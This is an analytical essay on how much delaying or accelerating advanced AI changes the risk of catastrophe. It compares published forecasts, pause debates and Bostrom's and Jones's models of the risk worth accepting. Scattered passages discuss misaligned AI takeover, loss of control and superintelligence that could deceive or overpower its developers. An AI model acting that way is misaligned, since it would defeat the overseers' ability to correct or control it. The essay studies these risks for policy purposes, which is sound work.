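When the leading developer pauses alone, the field gains at most the time its rivals need to catch up. Such a pause is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in capabilities across the field, but the leader may lose its influence over how the final steps toward advanced AI are taken.

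Most of the objections to a pause don't apply when a company decides against a release that would have brought advanced AI forward by a month. The investment and new competitors that the release would have attracted also arrive later, or never. There is no ban to enforce or hide from, and no date on which one ends. Two of the arguments for speed might still apply, since the public has less experience with AI and a less careful company may make a similar release first.

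A one-month ban can't fully reverse the company's release. Suppose advanced AI was due in January 2031 and the release moves it to December 2030. A later ban might move it back to January, but the extra chip factories and new competitors would remain, leaving a larger overhang and a closer race than if the release had never happened. A person can therefore accept everything Belrose says about bans and still think the company should not have sped up AI.

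## What estimates exist of the risk that a year changes, and why do they differ so much?

To estimate how much it changes the probability of catastrophe, a company that accelerates advanced AI needs to know how many weeks of that acceleration will last and how much risk each year of acceleration adds. Published figures imply that a year adds anywhere from about 0.03 to 35 percentage points. If advanced AI arrives a month early, the added risk could therefore be anywhere from one in 36,000 to nearly three in 100.

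Few people have directly estimated how much a year changes the risk. Many of the figures come from subtracting one forecast of the risk from another and dividing by the years between them, which can give a misleading answer.

### Forecasts for different arrival dates

In September 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland knew of surveys on how dangerous AI is and on when it will arrive, but of none on how the danger depends on the arrival date. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), he gave his own probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived in each of five periods, and invited others to do the same.

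The forecasting site Metaculus opened a similar question that October, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The 2025 figures on the page appear to be the combined forecasts of the site's users, though they aren't clearly labeled.

| AGI arrives | Risk, Lifland | Points per year since the previous period | Risk, Metaculus | Points per year since the previous period |
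|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | | 50% | |
| 2025 to 2030 | 60% | 1.4 | 50% | 0 |
| 2030 to 2040 | 55% | 0.67 | 28% | 2.9 |
| 2040 to 2060 | 50% | 0.33 | 16% | 0.8 |
| After 2060 | 45% | No midpoint | 15% (up to 2100) | 0.03 |

Each yearly figure is the fall in risk between two periods divided by the number of years between their midpoints. For example, the midpoint of 2025 to 2030 is 7.5 years before the midpoint of 2030 to 2040. Lifland's risk estimate falls by 5 percentage points between those periods, which is 0.67 points a year. The next two midpoints are 15 years apart, so another 5-point fall is 0.33 points a year.

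His forecasts change by 5 points from each period to the next, so his yearly figure halves only because the periods get longer. If he rounded each forecast to the nearest 5 points, the true change could be anything from zero to 10 points, and the yearly figure of 0.67 could be anything up to 1.3. He described the forecasts as exploratory and very rough.

Lifland's reasons are more informative than the exact numbers. He divided the 50% of futures that go well into three groups:

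| How humanity succeeds | Probability | Effect of a later arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and ordinary care is enough | 10% | Little, perhaps a small benefit |
| Researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with help from weaker AI | 20% | Probably the largest benefit, from more research and a bigger field |
| Hard technical work succeeds with a lot of help from governments and coordination | 20% | Unclear, perhaps a small benefit |

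He was unsure about the last group because if advanced AI arrived later, there would probably be more warning accidents first, but the companies leading the race by then might not care about alignment at all.

The Metaculus risk stays at 50% until 2030, drops by 22 points in the next period and barely changes after 2060. These figures would put the effect of a one-year shift at zero or 2.9 points, depending on the decade. The drop around 2030 may have more to do with how the question divides up time than with anything forecasters expect to happen that year. Forecasters also have little reason to be accurate, because the question is due to resolve in 2125 and nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction from AGI.

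### Why the gap between two forecasts is not the effect of a year

A forecast of the risk if AGI arrives in 2050 covers futures that differ from others in more than the date. AGI might take that long because it is very hard to build, because a war destroyed the chip factories, or because governments banned it. Any of these causes could itself change the risk.

Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build. If it is easy, many groups can build it and the risk of catastrophe is 60%. If it is hard, the risk is 40%. Suppose also that the arrival date doesn't affect either figure. If 80% of early arrivals come from the easy case, compared with 20% of late ones, a careful forecaster would put the risk at 56% for an early arrival and 44% for a late one. If the two dates are 15 years apart, the risk appears to fall by 0.8 percentage points per year of delay, but delaying AGI would not reduce it at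 all.

The same problem can also hide a real benefit of delay. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of elifland's thread, someone who appears to be Daniel Kokotajlo explained why his risk estimates for late AGI were higher than he had expected. He thought AGI would come soon, so when he imagined it arriving in 2042, he was partly imagining very odd futures. In one, a frightening accident in 2025 leads to a successful ban, and 15 years later North Korea builds AGI anyway. By then AI would be cheaper to build and progress would be faster, so he expected such futures to be more dangerous than an ordinary slow path. He was also very unsure about any risk estimate for a late arrival.

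Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 55% if advanced AI arrives early, 70% if it arrives late after a failed ban, and 40% if it arrives late without one. If a quarter of late arrivals follow failed bans, the average risk for late arrivals is 47.5%. That is 7.5 points below the risk for an early arrival, but a delay without a failed ban would lower the risk by 15 points.

Comparing different people's forecasts is even less reliable. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a conference. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation between date and risk was only −0.25.

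Given the spread of the answers, that correlation implies that people who expected AGI one year later gave a risk about 1.6 points lower on average. But temperament could explain this, since someone who finds today's models very impressive may both expect AGI sooner and fear it more. A correlation this weak among 59 people could also easily be due to chance.

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by describing a single future and one cause of delay. For example, fires at several chip factories might set every AI developer back by a year without changing anyone's opinion about AI. The effect of the one-year delay is the difference in risk between this future and the same one without the fires.

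### Estimates of a deliberate delay

Other figures estimate how much a delay would reduce the risk. For example, *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that each year of alignment work would lower it by one percentage point.

*Pausing AI is positive expected value* argues for a much longer delay. It gives a 50% chance that AI goes right if superintelligence arrives by 2034 and a 70% chance if it arrives in 2100, a gain of 20 percentage points over 66 years, or about 0.3 points a year. The 50% is meant to be generous to optimists, and the author's own estimate is much lower. If the author kept the 70% estimate for 2100, a starting chance of 20%, for instance, would raise the yearly gain to about 0.76 points.

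People who have a short, well-timed pause in mind give much larger estimates. In an online debate, one participant puts the risk of a misaligned AI takeover at about 30% and thinks a two-year pause could cut it by a third to a half, or 10 to 15 percentage points. That is 5 to 7.5 points per year. The pause would start once AI systems could automate all safety-relevant work. During it, companies could keep selling and applying AI, and perhaps make it cheaper, but could not increase its general ability.

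The participant reasons that this period might otherwise last only a few months, with perhaps 7% of the effort going to alignment. A two-year pause could make the period about ten times as long and raise alignment's share of the effort to 70%, which together would mean about a hundred times as much late alignment work.

Whether this would halve the risk depends on how much the earlier work counts. In Cotton-Barratt's model with a thousandfold range of difficulty, a hundredfold increase in total effort adds 67 percentage points to the chance of solving alignment. But if the late work would otherwise be 1% of the total, increasing it a hundredfold only doubles the total, which adds 10 points. The participant expects the late work to matter most, because AI systems would speed it up and earlier lessons might not carry over to those systems.

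The other side of the debate puts the risk of extinction from AI over the next 30 years at 4% and doubts that a one-year pause would reduce it much. On this view, safety research depends on feedback from real use, which a pause would interrupt. The supporter of a pause replies that very fast progress would interrupt the feedback anyway, since people would have only months to learn how the new systems behave.

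Their estimates of extinction risk are close. The supporter thinks only about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction, which gives an overall extinction risk of about 6%. If the pause cut that risk in the same proportion, it would remove 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. They disagree about the pause mainly because they disagree about what researchers would learn during it.

The largest figure comes from the AI Futures Project scenario behind Gan's model, in which a 12-month pause that also stops chip growth lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. That drop of 35 percentage points is over 50 times Lifland's figure for the late 2020s.

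### The estimates side by side

Some of the estimates in this table are averages over decades, and the monthly figures simply divide the yearly ones by twelve.

| Source | Date | What counts as catastrophe | Method | Points per year | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, late 2020s to 2030s | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Gap between forecasts | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Lifland, 2030s to mid-century | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Gap between forecasts | 0.33 | 0.03 |
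| Metaculus, late 2020s to 2030s | 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AGI | Gap between forecasts | 2.9 | 0.24 |
| Metaculus, after mid-century | 2025 | Existential catastrophe from AGI | Gap between forecasts | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* | 2022 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Guess about a year of alignment work | 1 | 0.08 |
| *Pausing AI is positive expected value* | About 2024 | AI does not go right | Average over a 66-year delay | 0.3 | 0.03 |
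| Commenter on Soares | 2022 | Lost value of the future | Guess about each doubling of the time available | 0.16 to 0.32 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Supporter of a two-year pause | 2025 or later | Misaligned AI takeover | Judgement about a late pause | 5 to 7.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Bostrom, a year before AGI exists | 2026 | Extinction | Illustrative rates | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Bostrom, the year after AGI exists | 2026 | Extinction | Illustrative rates | 6.7 | 0.6 |
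| Gan, from an AI Futures Project scenario | 2026 | Loss of control over AI | Model fitted to a scenario | 35 | 2.9 |

When progress is uneven, the first month can differ a lot from the monthly average. In Bostrom's model, for example, the risk falls by about 1.5 percentage points in the first month after AGI exists, more than twice the monthly average for that year.

Most figures for ordinary time before AGI are between 0.3 and 3 points a year, and the figures above 5 all concern a pause at or near the end of development. This is only a loose pattern, because the estimates aren't independent, as several of the people who made them read the same forums and had seen each other's arguments. Greenblatt's plans would also average nearly 7 points a year, but they combine extra time with more political will.

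### What is a day of delay worth?

Some cost-effectiveness estimates measure how much a delay is worth rather than how much it changes the risk, and they can be mistaken for estimates of risk per year. A calculation on the EA Forum values a one-day delay of AGI at about $500 million. It assumes a 10% chance that AGI causes extinction and a population of roughly ten billion, so a day's delay gives people an expected one billion extra days of life. It values each of those days at about $0.50, the price at which the charity evaluator GiveWell can buy a day of life.

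This calculation includes only the extra day that people live before a possible extinction, so it would give the same answer if the delay did nothing to make AI safer. Accounting for any change in the risk requires a second term.

Suppose a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so a day's delay lowers it by about 0.0027 points. With eight billion people alive, that day saves an expected 220,000 lives. If each of those people would live another 40 years, that is about 3.2 billion days of life. The day's delay also postpones any extinction by a day, which at a 10% risk adds only an expected 0.8 billion days of life. The lower risk is therefore worth about four times as much as the postponement, even before counting future generations. If a year's delay lowers the risk by only 0.1 points, the postponement is worth more.

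A commenter on the calculation pointed out that nobody is offering to sell a day's delay for $500 million. The $0.50 reflects what health charities can currently do with extra money. If many good ways to delay AGI existed, donors would run out of money long before paying $500 million for each day of delay.

It is also hard to estimate how much a given effort would delay AI. Akash (2022) argues in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that many people working on alignment should try to slow AI down instead. Linch, a commenter on the post, guesses that about 300 people were then working on alignment and 30,000 on advancing AI capabilities. One more alignment researcher would therefore increase alignment work by 1/300, while offsetting one capabilities researcher would reduce capabilities work by only 1/30,000. By this reckoning, a person would have to be a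 hundred times better at slowing AI down than at alignment research for the switch to make sense.

The comparison assumes that delaying AI means offsetting the work of individual researchers. A law or a widely accepted safety test could slow thousands of them at once. But either could also fail completely, so the expected delay depends on a probability of success that nobody knows well.

PauseAI, which is building an international movement for a pause, calls funding it "one of the highest value-for-money contributions" to reducing AI risk. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of bringing about a one-year pause that would not otherwise happen. If the pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, the campaign's expected reduction is 0.01 points. If the pause would lower the risk by 0.03 points, the expected reduction is 0.0003 points, and if it would lower the risk by 35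 points, 0.35 points. Two donors who agree on the campaign's chances could therefore still differ a thousandfold on its value.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Most of the difference between the estimates comes from a few assumptions that are multiplied together. In the simplest case, the amount by which a year lowers the risk is the risk at the start of the year multiplied by the fraction of it that safety work removes that year. If the risk starts at 1% and safety work removes 1% of it, the year lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 10% of it, the year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, 500 times as much.

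The next table starts from a 20% risk of AI takeover, which falls by a tenth of its value with each year of delay, and assumes the delay affects the whole field. On those assumptions, a one-year delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Low case | Points per year | High case | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
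| Starting risk | 3% | 0.3 | 50% | 5 |
| Rate of safety progress | 2% a year | 0.4 | 25% a year | 5 |
| Timing, at Bostrom's rates | A year before AGI exists | 1.0 | The first year after AGI exists | 8.6 |
| Kind of delay | Only the leader pauses, and rivals catch up in seven weeks | 0.3 | The whole field waits a year | 2 |
| What counts as catastrophe | Only extinction, if a quarter of takeovers cause it | 0.5 | Any takeover | 2 |

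People disagree most about the starting risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among superforecasters, generalists with unusually accurate records, was 0.38%. Across both groups, answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%, even without the highest and lowest 5%. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, one year of it lowers the risk by about 0.04 percentage points using the median superforecaster's estimate and 0.3 points using the median expert's.

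A pessimist doesn't necessarily get a larger estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 95% because alignment seems nearly impossible may expect a year to remove only 1% of that risk, or about one percentage point. Someone who puts it at 20% and expects rapid progress may expect a year to remove a tenth of it or more, which is at least two points. Believing that alignment is hard raises a person's estimate of the starting risk and lowers the rate of progress they expect.

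In the timing row, a year spent before AGI exists removes 5% of the risk, and a year spent studying the finished system removes about 43%. Other researchers also expect later work to be worth much more. One participant in the discussion of Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* guessed that most of the safety community's current work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe.

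On that view, speeding up AI could even have lowered the risk in early years. The same participant thought that faster progress had been beneficial until about the time of GPT-3, because an earlier start would have given people more time to study capable models before dangerous ones arrived. The participant expected that the world would probably have been in a better position if GPT-3 had appeared in 2010. Conjecture agreed that faster progress had once been harmless or beneficial, but thought that this stopped being true at about GPT-2. The effect of a year on the risk therefore depends on whether that year moves the whole path of AI progress or adds time at a particular stage.

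A year's pause by a single company lowers the risk by only about 0.3 percentage points because rivals overtake it after seven weeks. A year's pause by the whole field would lower it by about 2 points, or about 1.3 if chips kept accumulating and removed a third of the benefit, as in Gan's equations.

Definitions account for a smaller but avoidable part of the disagreement. One respondent to the February 2026 survey put the chance of human extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily make the future bad. Another didn't count disempowerment at all if human preferences still had a major influence. These respondents could expect exactly the same events and still give different numbers for the value of a year.

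An estimate of takeover risk also leaves out how good the future is if humans stay in control. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* treats this as a separate quantity that may change with when advanced AI arrives. If an extra year gave governments time to prevent a small group from seizing power with obedient AI, that year might be very valuable even if it didn't lower the risk of misaligned takeover. This omission could be large, since 43 of the 59 respondents in the 2026 survey wanted more resources for preventing takeovers by humans who use AI.

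These disagreements multiply. If two people differ by a factor of four on the starting risk, on the rate of safety progress and on the share of takeovers that count as catastrophes, their answers differ by a factor of 64.

### Is the first year worth as much as the tenth?

Dividing the value of a long delay by its length gives the average value of a year, and the first year could be worth much more or much less than that. With the exponential curve, the first year is always worth the most. But that curve treats alignment as one problem, and if humanity has to solve several, a later year can be worth more than the first.

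Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of solving a problem with no delay, and every ten years of delay halves the chance of failure. After a delay of x years, the chance of success is

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

If a good outcome requires solving four such problems, and success on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of solving them all is f(x)^4.

| Delay so far | Chance of success, one problem | Points added by the next year | Chance of success, four problems | Points added by the next year |
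|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3.3 | 6% | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 75% | 1.7 | 32% | 2.9 |
| 20 years | 88% | 0.8 | 59% | 2.3 |
| 30 years | 94% | 0.4 | 77% | 1.4 |

If only one problem must be solved, the first year of delay is the most valuable, but if four must all be solved, the value of each extra year rises for the first ten years and then falls. Early on, solving one problem does little good because the others will probably remain unsolved. Someone who believes that humanity must align AI, keep it secure, decide wisely what to do with it and avoid a seizure of power may therefore value a one-year pause at much less than a tenth of the value of a ten-year pause.

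The calculation doesn't account for how solving one problem could help solve the next. If a safe AI assistant could solve the remaining three, the problems would be more like a single problem, and early years would again be worth the most.

A long delay could also change who does the research. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that cognitive enhancement could lower AI risk. If safe ways to raise human intelligence became available during the delay, each new generation of researchers might work much faster than the last. A one-year pause would be too short for this. Governments might also need several years to understand the problem well enough to act sensibly. If so, most of the benefit would come in the year they started to do so.

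Later years of delay can also reduce the risk by less than the curve suggests. A government that is slowing AI down may lose control of the process through a war, a coup or an election. One supporter of strong government action guesses that such a shock has about a 1% chance each year. If it would add 20 percentage points to the risk, each further year of waiting adds 0.2 points. This hardly matters in the first years of a productive pause, but it could outweigh the benefit of waiting once safety research has slowed.

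For a product release that moves AI by a few weeks, the relevant figure is how much the first year of delay changes the risk. *Pausing AI is positive expected value* doesn't give that figure, because its 0.3 points a year is an average over 66 years. If the risk falls exponentially from 50% to 30% over that period, the first year removes about 0.39 points. If the improvement depends on enhanced researchers who finish their training in 2060, the first year may remove almost nothing.

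### What could evidence settle?

People have tried to resolve disagreements about the starting risk, with little success. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study in which sceptics and people concerned about AI searched together for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other's view during the study. Their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart, and the participants' forecasts implied that answering one of the best questions would close the gap by about one point.

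The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed more about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. The two groups therefore disagree partly about how soon harm will come and how bad it will be, and evidence from the next few years cannot settle much of that.

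A better estimate of the starting risk might not change the estimated effect of a year on risk by much. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, revising the starting risk by one percentage point changes that effect by 0.1 points. Evidence about the rate of safety progress could matter more. For someone who puts the starting risk at 20%, learning that safety work removes 10% of the risk each year rather than 2% raises the estimated effect of a year from 0.4 to 2 points.

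Researchers could collect evidence about that rate. For each new generation of models, they could record how long it takes to find a serious failure, how long it takes to fix it, and whether the fix still works on the next generation. If fixes kept working on stronger models, that would support the higher rates. OpenAI and Anthropic could also publish what their safety teams achieved during the pauses of 2026 and during the same number of weeks before them. Part of those pauses went to containment, so the comparison would be weaker evidence about alignment research, but it would still be better than a guess because the length of the pauses is known and their results can be measured.

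In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues offer a way to choose which evidence to look for. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on AI risk. They then estimated how informative each answer would be about whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. Researchers could use the same method to study how much a year's change in timing affects the risk. An interviewer could ask whether an accident in 2028 would change the expected benefit of a one-year pause, rather than whether it would make extinction more likely.

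Researchers can also partly measure the kind of delay by observing how fast rivals catch up and whether chip production slows when companies cut their spending. Clearer questions would be enough to resolve disagreements about definitions. A survey could ask people to estimate the risks of takeover, disempowerment and extinction separately, first assuming advanced AI arrives when they expect, and then assuming the same future except that a stated cause delays it by one year. The answers would still be opinions, but researchers would not have to subtract forecasts about different worlds.

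The hardest disagreement to settle is whether safety work on today's systems will carry over to a superintelligence that could deceive or overpower its developers. Good results on weaker models are some evidence that it will, but a sceptic can always reply that the dangerous failures appear only at the next level of capability. Two people who read the same experiments may therefore still expect very different benefits from a final year of work.

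## How much risk would it be worth taking to have advanced AI a year sooner?

Even if everyone agreed that delaying advanced AI by a year would lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, they would still have to decide whether the delay was worth it. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and some people would die during the delay who might otherwise have received those benefits. A person's acceptable exchange rate is the most added risk they would accept to avoid the delay. It can range from less than a millionth of a percentage point to nearly three points, depending on whose lives count and what advanced AI would do for them.

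### If future generations count fully

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological progress by over ten million years. He reasoned that the future could last billions of years and hold far more people than are alive today.

A simple example gives a similar figure. Suppose a good future would last a billion years, and every year of it counts equally. Raising its probability by one percentage point is then worth ten million years. Starting it a year sooner adds only one year, so it justifies at most a ten-millionth of a percentage point of added risk.

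At that exchange rate, the benefits of getting AI sooner hardly matter, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether waiting lowers the total risk, which it sometimes doesn't. In Binder's model, when the risk from AI is 20% and the background extinction rate is 0.1% a year, waiting a year adds about 0.08 percentage points of risk. That is 800,000 times the risk worth taking just to have AI a year sooner.

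Many people don't think that failing to create future people is as bad as letting living people die. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves out future generations and asks only what would be best for people who already exist. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he says he considers this only one part of ethics, but one worth studying separately.

### If only people alive today count

About 62 million people die every year (170,000 a day), or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would prevent most of these deaths by lowering everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Average remaining life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 1,400.

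If the alternative is never building superintelligence, a life expectancy of 1,400 years could justify taking a very large risk. A launch with a 95% chance of killing everyone would still give people an average of 70 more years (5% of 1,400), compared with 40 if nobody ever launched. The break-even risk is 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

The choice is usually between launching now and launching later, however, and for that Bostrom uses this formula:

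E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

E(t) is the number of years a person alive today can expect to live if the launch happens after t years. The yearly death rate is m0 before the launch, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 (2.5%), and m1 after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400 (0.07%). As in the simple risk curve, p0 is the risk of a launch today and r is the rate at which safety work lowers it.

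The first term is the time the person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that the person survives until the launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer, but some people die who would otherwise have lived to see it succeed. If p is the risk at the time of launch, the two effects balance when

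r·p = m0·(1 − p) − m1

The left side is the yearly fall in risk. The right side is the acceptable exchange rate for people alive today. It subtracts m1 because people who wait still enjoy a year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of what a successful launch would give them. Solving for the launch time gives

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0·(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

If the expression in square brackets is below 1, the best choice is to launch at once.

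Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is 0.105. Waiting initially lowers the risk at a rate of 2.1 percentage points a year, and the acceptable exchange rate is 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or 1.9 points, so waiting is worthwhile until the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes about eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting lowers it by only 0.5 points a year, while the acceptable exchange rate is 2.3 points, so it is better to launch at once.

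The best wait can be short when safety progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because most of the risk is soon gone. In the model, the best wait at a 20% initial risk is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 2.6 years if it falls by half, and 9.5 months if it falls by 99%. With no safety progress, the best wait in the model is zero even at a 95% risk.

### Which death rate should we use?

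Bostrom's 2.5% annual death rate is more than three times the actual one. He gets it by assuming that a person with 40 years left has the same chance of dying every year. But most deaths come late in life, and only about 0.75% of people will die in the coming year.

This changes the result a lot. In the model, everyone who survives until a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years, whatever their age, so the loss from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. With a death rate of 0.75%, the acceptable exchange rate at a 20% risk falls from 1.9 points to 0.53. It is then worth waiting 11.4 years instead of eight months, by which time the risk reaches 6%.

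The best wait is probably somewhat shorter, because the people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age. With a death rate of 1%, it is 8.6 years. If the risk starts at 5%, launching immediately is still best at either death rate.

How much risk is worth accepting also depends on a person's age. Suppose the risk from AI is 20%. Someone with a 5% chance of dying within a year should accept 3.9 percentage points of added risk to get superintelligence a year sooner, but someone with a 0.1% chance should accept only about 0.01 points. Getting it a year sooner does very little to reduce a healthy young adult's chance of dying, though they could die during a delay of several decades.

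Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would justify an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Someone who thinks life beyond about 70 adds little would favour a later launch. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because old people seem to want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

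Better medicine would also lower the acceptable exchange rate. If ordinary research halved the current death rate, the acceptable exchange rate at a 20% risk would fall from 0.53 points to 0.23. Bostrom agrees in his paper's discussion that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them) would make it reasonable to wait longer.

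### Discounting and risk aversion

So far, a year of life 1,000 years from now has counted as much as the next one, but many people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years are worth 18. Successful superintelligence then makes a life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, so people should be less willing to risk their lives for it.

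Bostrom calculates the following waits for a risk that falls by a tenth each year. They all use his 2.5% death rate.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1.5% discount rate | Launch at once | 1.7 years | 10.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 5% discount rate | Launch at once | 3.8 years | 12.5 years |
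| 3%, and life becomes twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| The same, with medium risk aversion | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |
| The same, with high risk aversion | Launch at once | 1.9 years | 9.0 years |

Discounting the future favors a longer wait if superintelligence only makes life longer. If it also makes life better, an impatient person has a reason to hurry, because the improvement would start sooner. But with a 3% discount rate, it is worth waiting whenever the risk is above 34%, no matter how good life would become.

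Risk aversion matters because most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by raising the length of a life, adjusted for discounting and quality, to a power below 1. In his medium case the power is 0.74, based on studies of how people value extra years. Without the other adjustments, a life of 1,400 years is worth about 14 times as much as one of 40 years. A person would want at least a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life before risking immediate death.

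The death rate affects the wait at a 20% risk more than any of these changes does. Using today's death rate lengthens the wait to around ten years, while the 5% discount rate lengthens it to 3.8 years.

### What is extra wealth worth?

Advanced AI could also make people richer, and economists can compare money with the risk of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, values an average life at about $10 million, as American government agencies do. At that value, avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head (about $85,000). If getting advanced AI a year sooner were worth $8,500 to each American, it would justify 0.085 percentage points of added risk.

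For larger gains in wealth, the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Spreading $10 million over 40 remaining years gives $250,000 a year, about 4.5 times what the average American consumes. Two common formulas for the value of a year of life, when consumption is c times its current level, are 4.5 + ln(c), which grows without limit, and 5.5 − 1/c, which never exceeds 5.5. Jones's calculations use the second kind. The table shows the one-time risk of death worth accepting to become richer immediately, without living any longer.

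| Consumption after AI | Risk accepted if value has no limit | Risk accepted if value has a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | 13% | 10% |
| 10 times | 34% | 17% |
| 100 times | 51% | 18% |
| 1,000 times | 61% | 18% |

With the limited formula, going from 100 times to 1,000 times today's consumption justifies almost no further risk. By contrast, doubling the number of years a person has left, at the same level of consumption, would justify a risk of up to 50%. This helps to explain a result that surprised Jones in an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). He asked how large a risk of killing everyone would be worth taking for economic growth of 10% a year, and found that relatively large risks could be worthwhile if AI also reduced mortality.

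The risk worth taking to get AI just one year sooner is much smaller. Someone with 40 years left who would become ten times richer loses one rich year if AI arrives a year later. Avoiding that loss justifies about 0.4 percentage points of added risk under the limited formula and 0.8 under the other. These figures assume that everyone gets rich as soon as AI arrives, which is very optimistic.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. They model a planner who decides on humanity's behalf whether to build AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. If the planner can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero, not building it is often the best choice. They find that this can change only if the value of consumption has no upper limit, so that extreme wealth can make up for the risk of extinction. Even then, the planner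 would pay a great deal to lower the risk.

Paying for safety is an alternative to waiting, and Jones (2025) estimates how much spending would be worthwhile if AI is coming anyway. His main example starts with a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. He assumes that spending can lower this risk to 0.5% at best, and that spending a full year's economic output would lower it to 0.75%. He concludes that the best level of spending is 15.8% of output every year, even if he gives no weight to future generations.

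This figure seems too high for the assumptions behind it. Over ten years, the spending would total about 1.6 years' output, or $134,000 per American, and would lower the risk by about a third of a percentage point. At $100,000 a point, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The model appears to compare ten years of spending with a single year of lost consumption. Jones's simpler argument doesn't have this problem. If people would pay $100,000 to avoid a one-point risk, they should be willing to spend up to $10,000 a year (about 12% of output) for ten years on anything that reliably removed it, though nobody knows whether such a thing exists.

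### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom published the case for speed and left the interests of future people for a later paper that may never appear. Policymakers could treat the results as advice, while Bostrom could say he was only working out what one ethical view implies. Bostrom states that his paper doesn't support any particular policy, but he ends it with practical advice to move quickly towards AGI and then slow down.

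Haggstrom's second objection is that the model counts years of healthy life, while people care about other things too. He expects most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit similarly argues that people want their children to have happy lives and the world to continue, and that some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, and that AI could help people understand the world better.

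Concern for humanity's future is harder to fit into the model. Habryka, whose estimate of ChatGPT's effect appeared earlier, thinks almost any politician would consider it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if all living people could expect happy lives. He points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a small chance of immortality. Another commenter doubts that this concern is very strong in practice, since people have fewer children than before and governments spend little on preventing extinction. But even a weak concern could matter a lot. If extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the acceptable exchange rate is a tenth as high.

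Another problem is that the model adds up years of life without regard to who gets them. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under the formula, a plan that was certain to kill 96% of people would therefore be acceptable if it gave the rest 1,400 years each. Many people who would consider a gamble with the same odds for everyone would reject that plan.

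In the model, death is also the worst outcome. One commenter worries about AI that obeys a few powerful people and keeps everyone else in permanent servitude. If a rushed launch is likely to lead to that, even someone who cares only about people alive now should accept less risk for each year gained.

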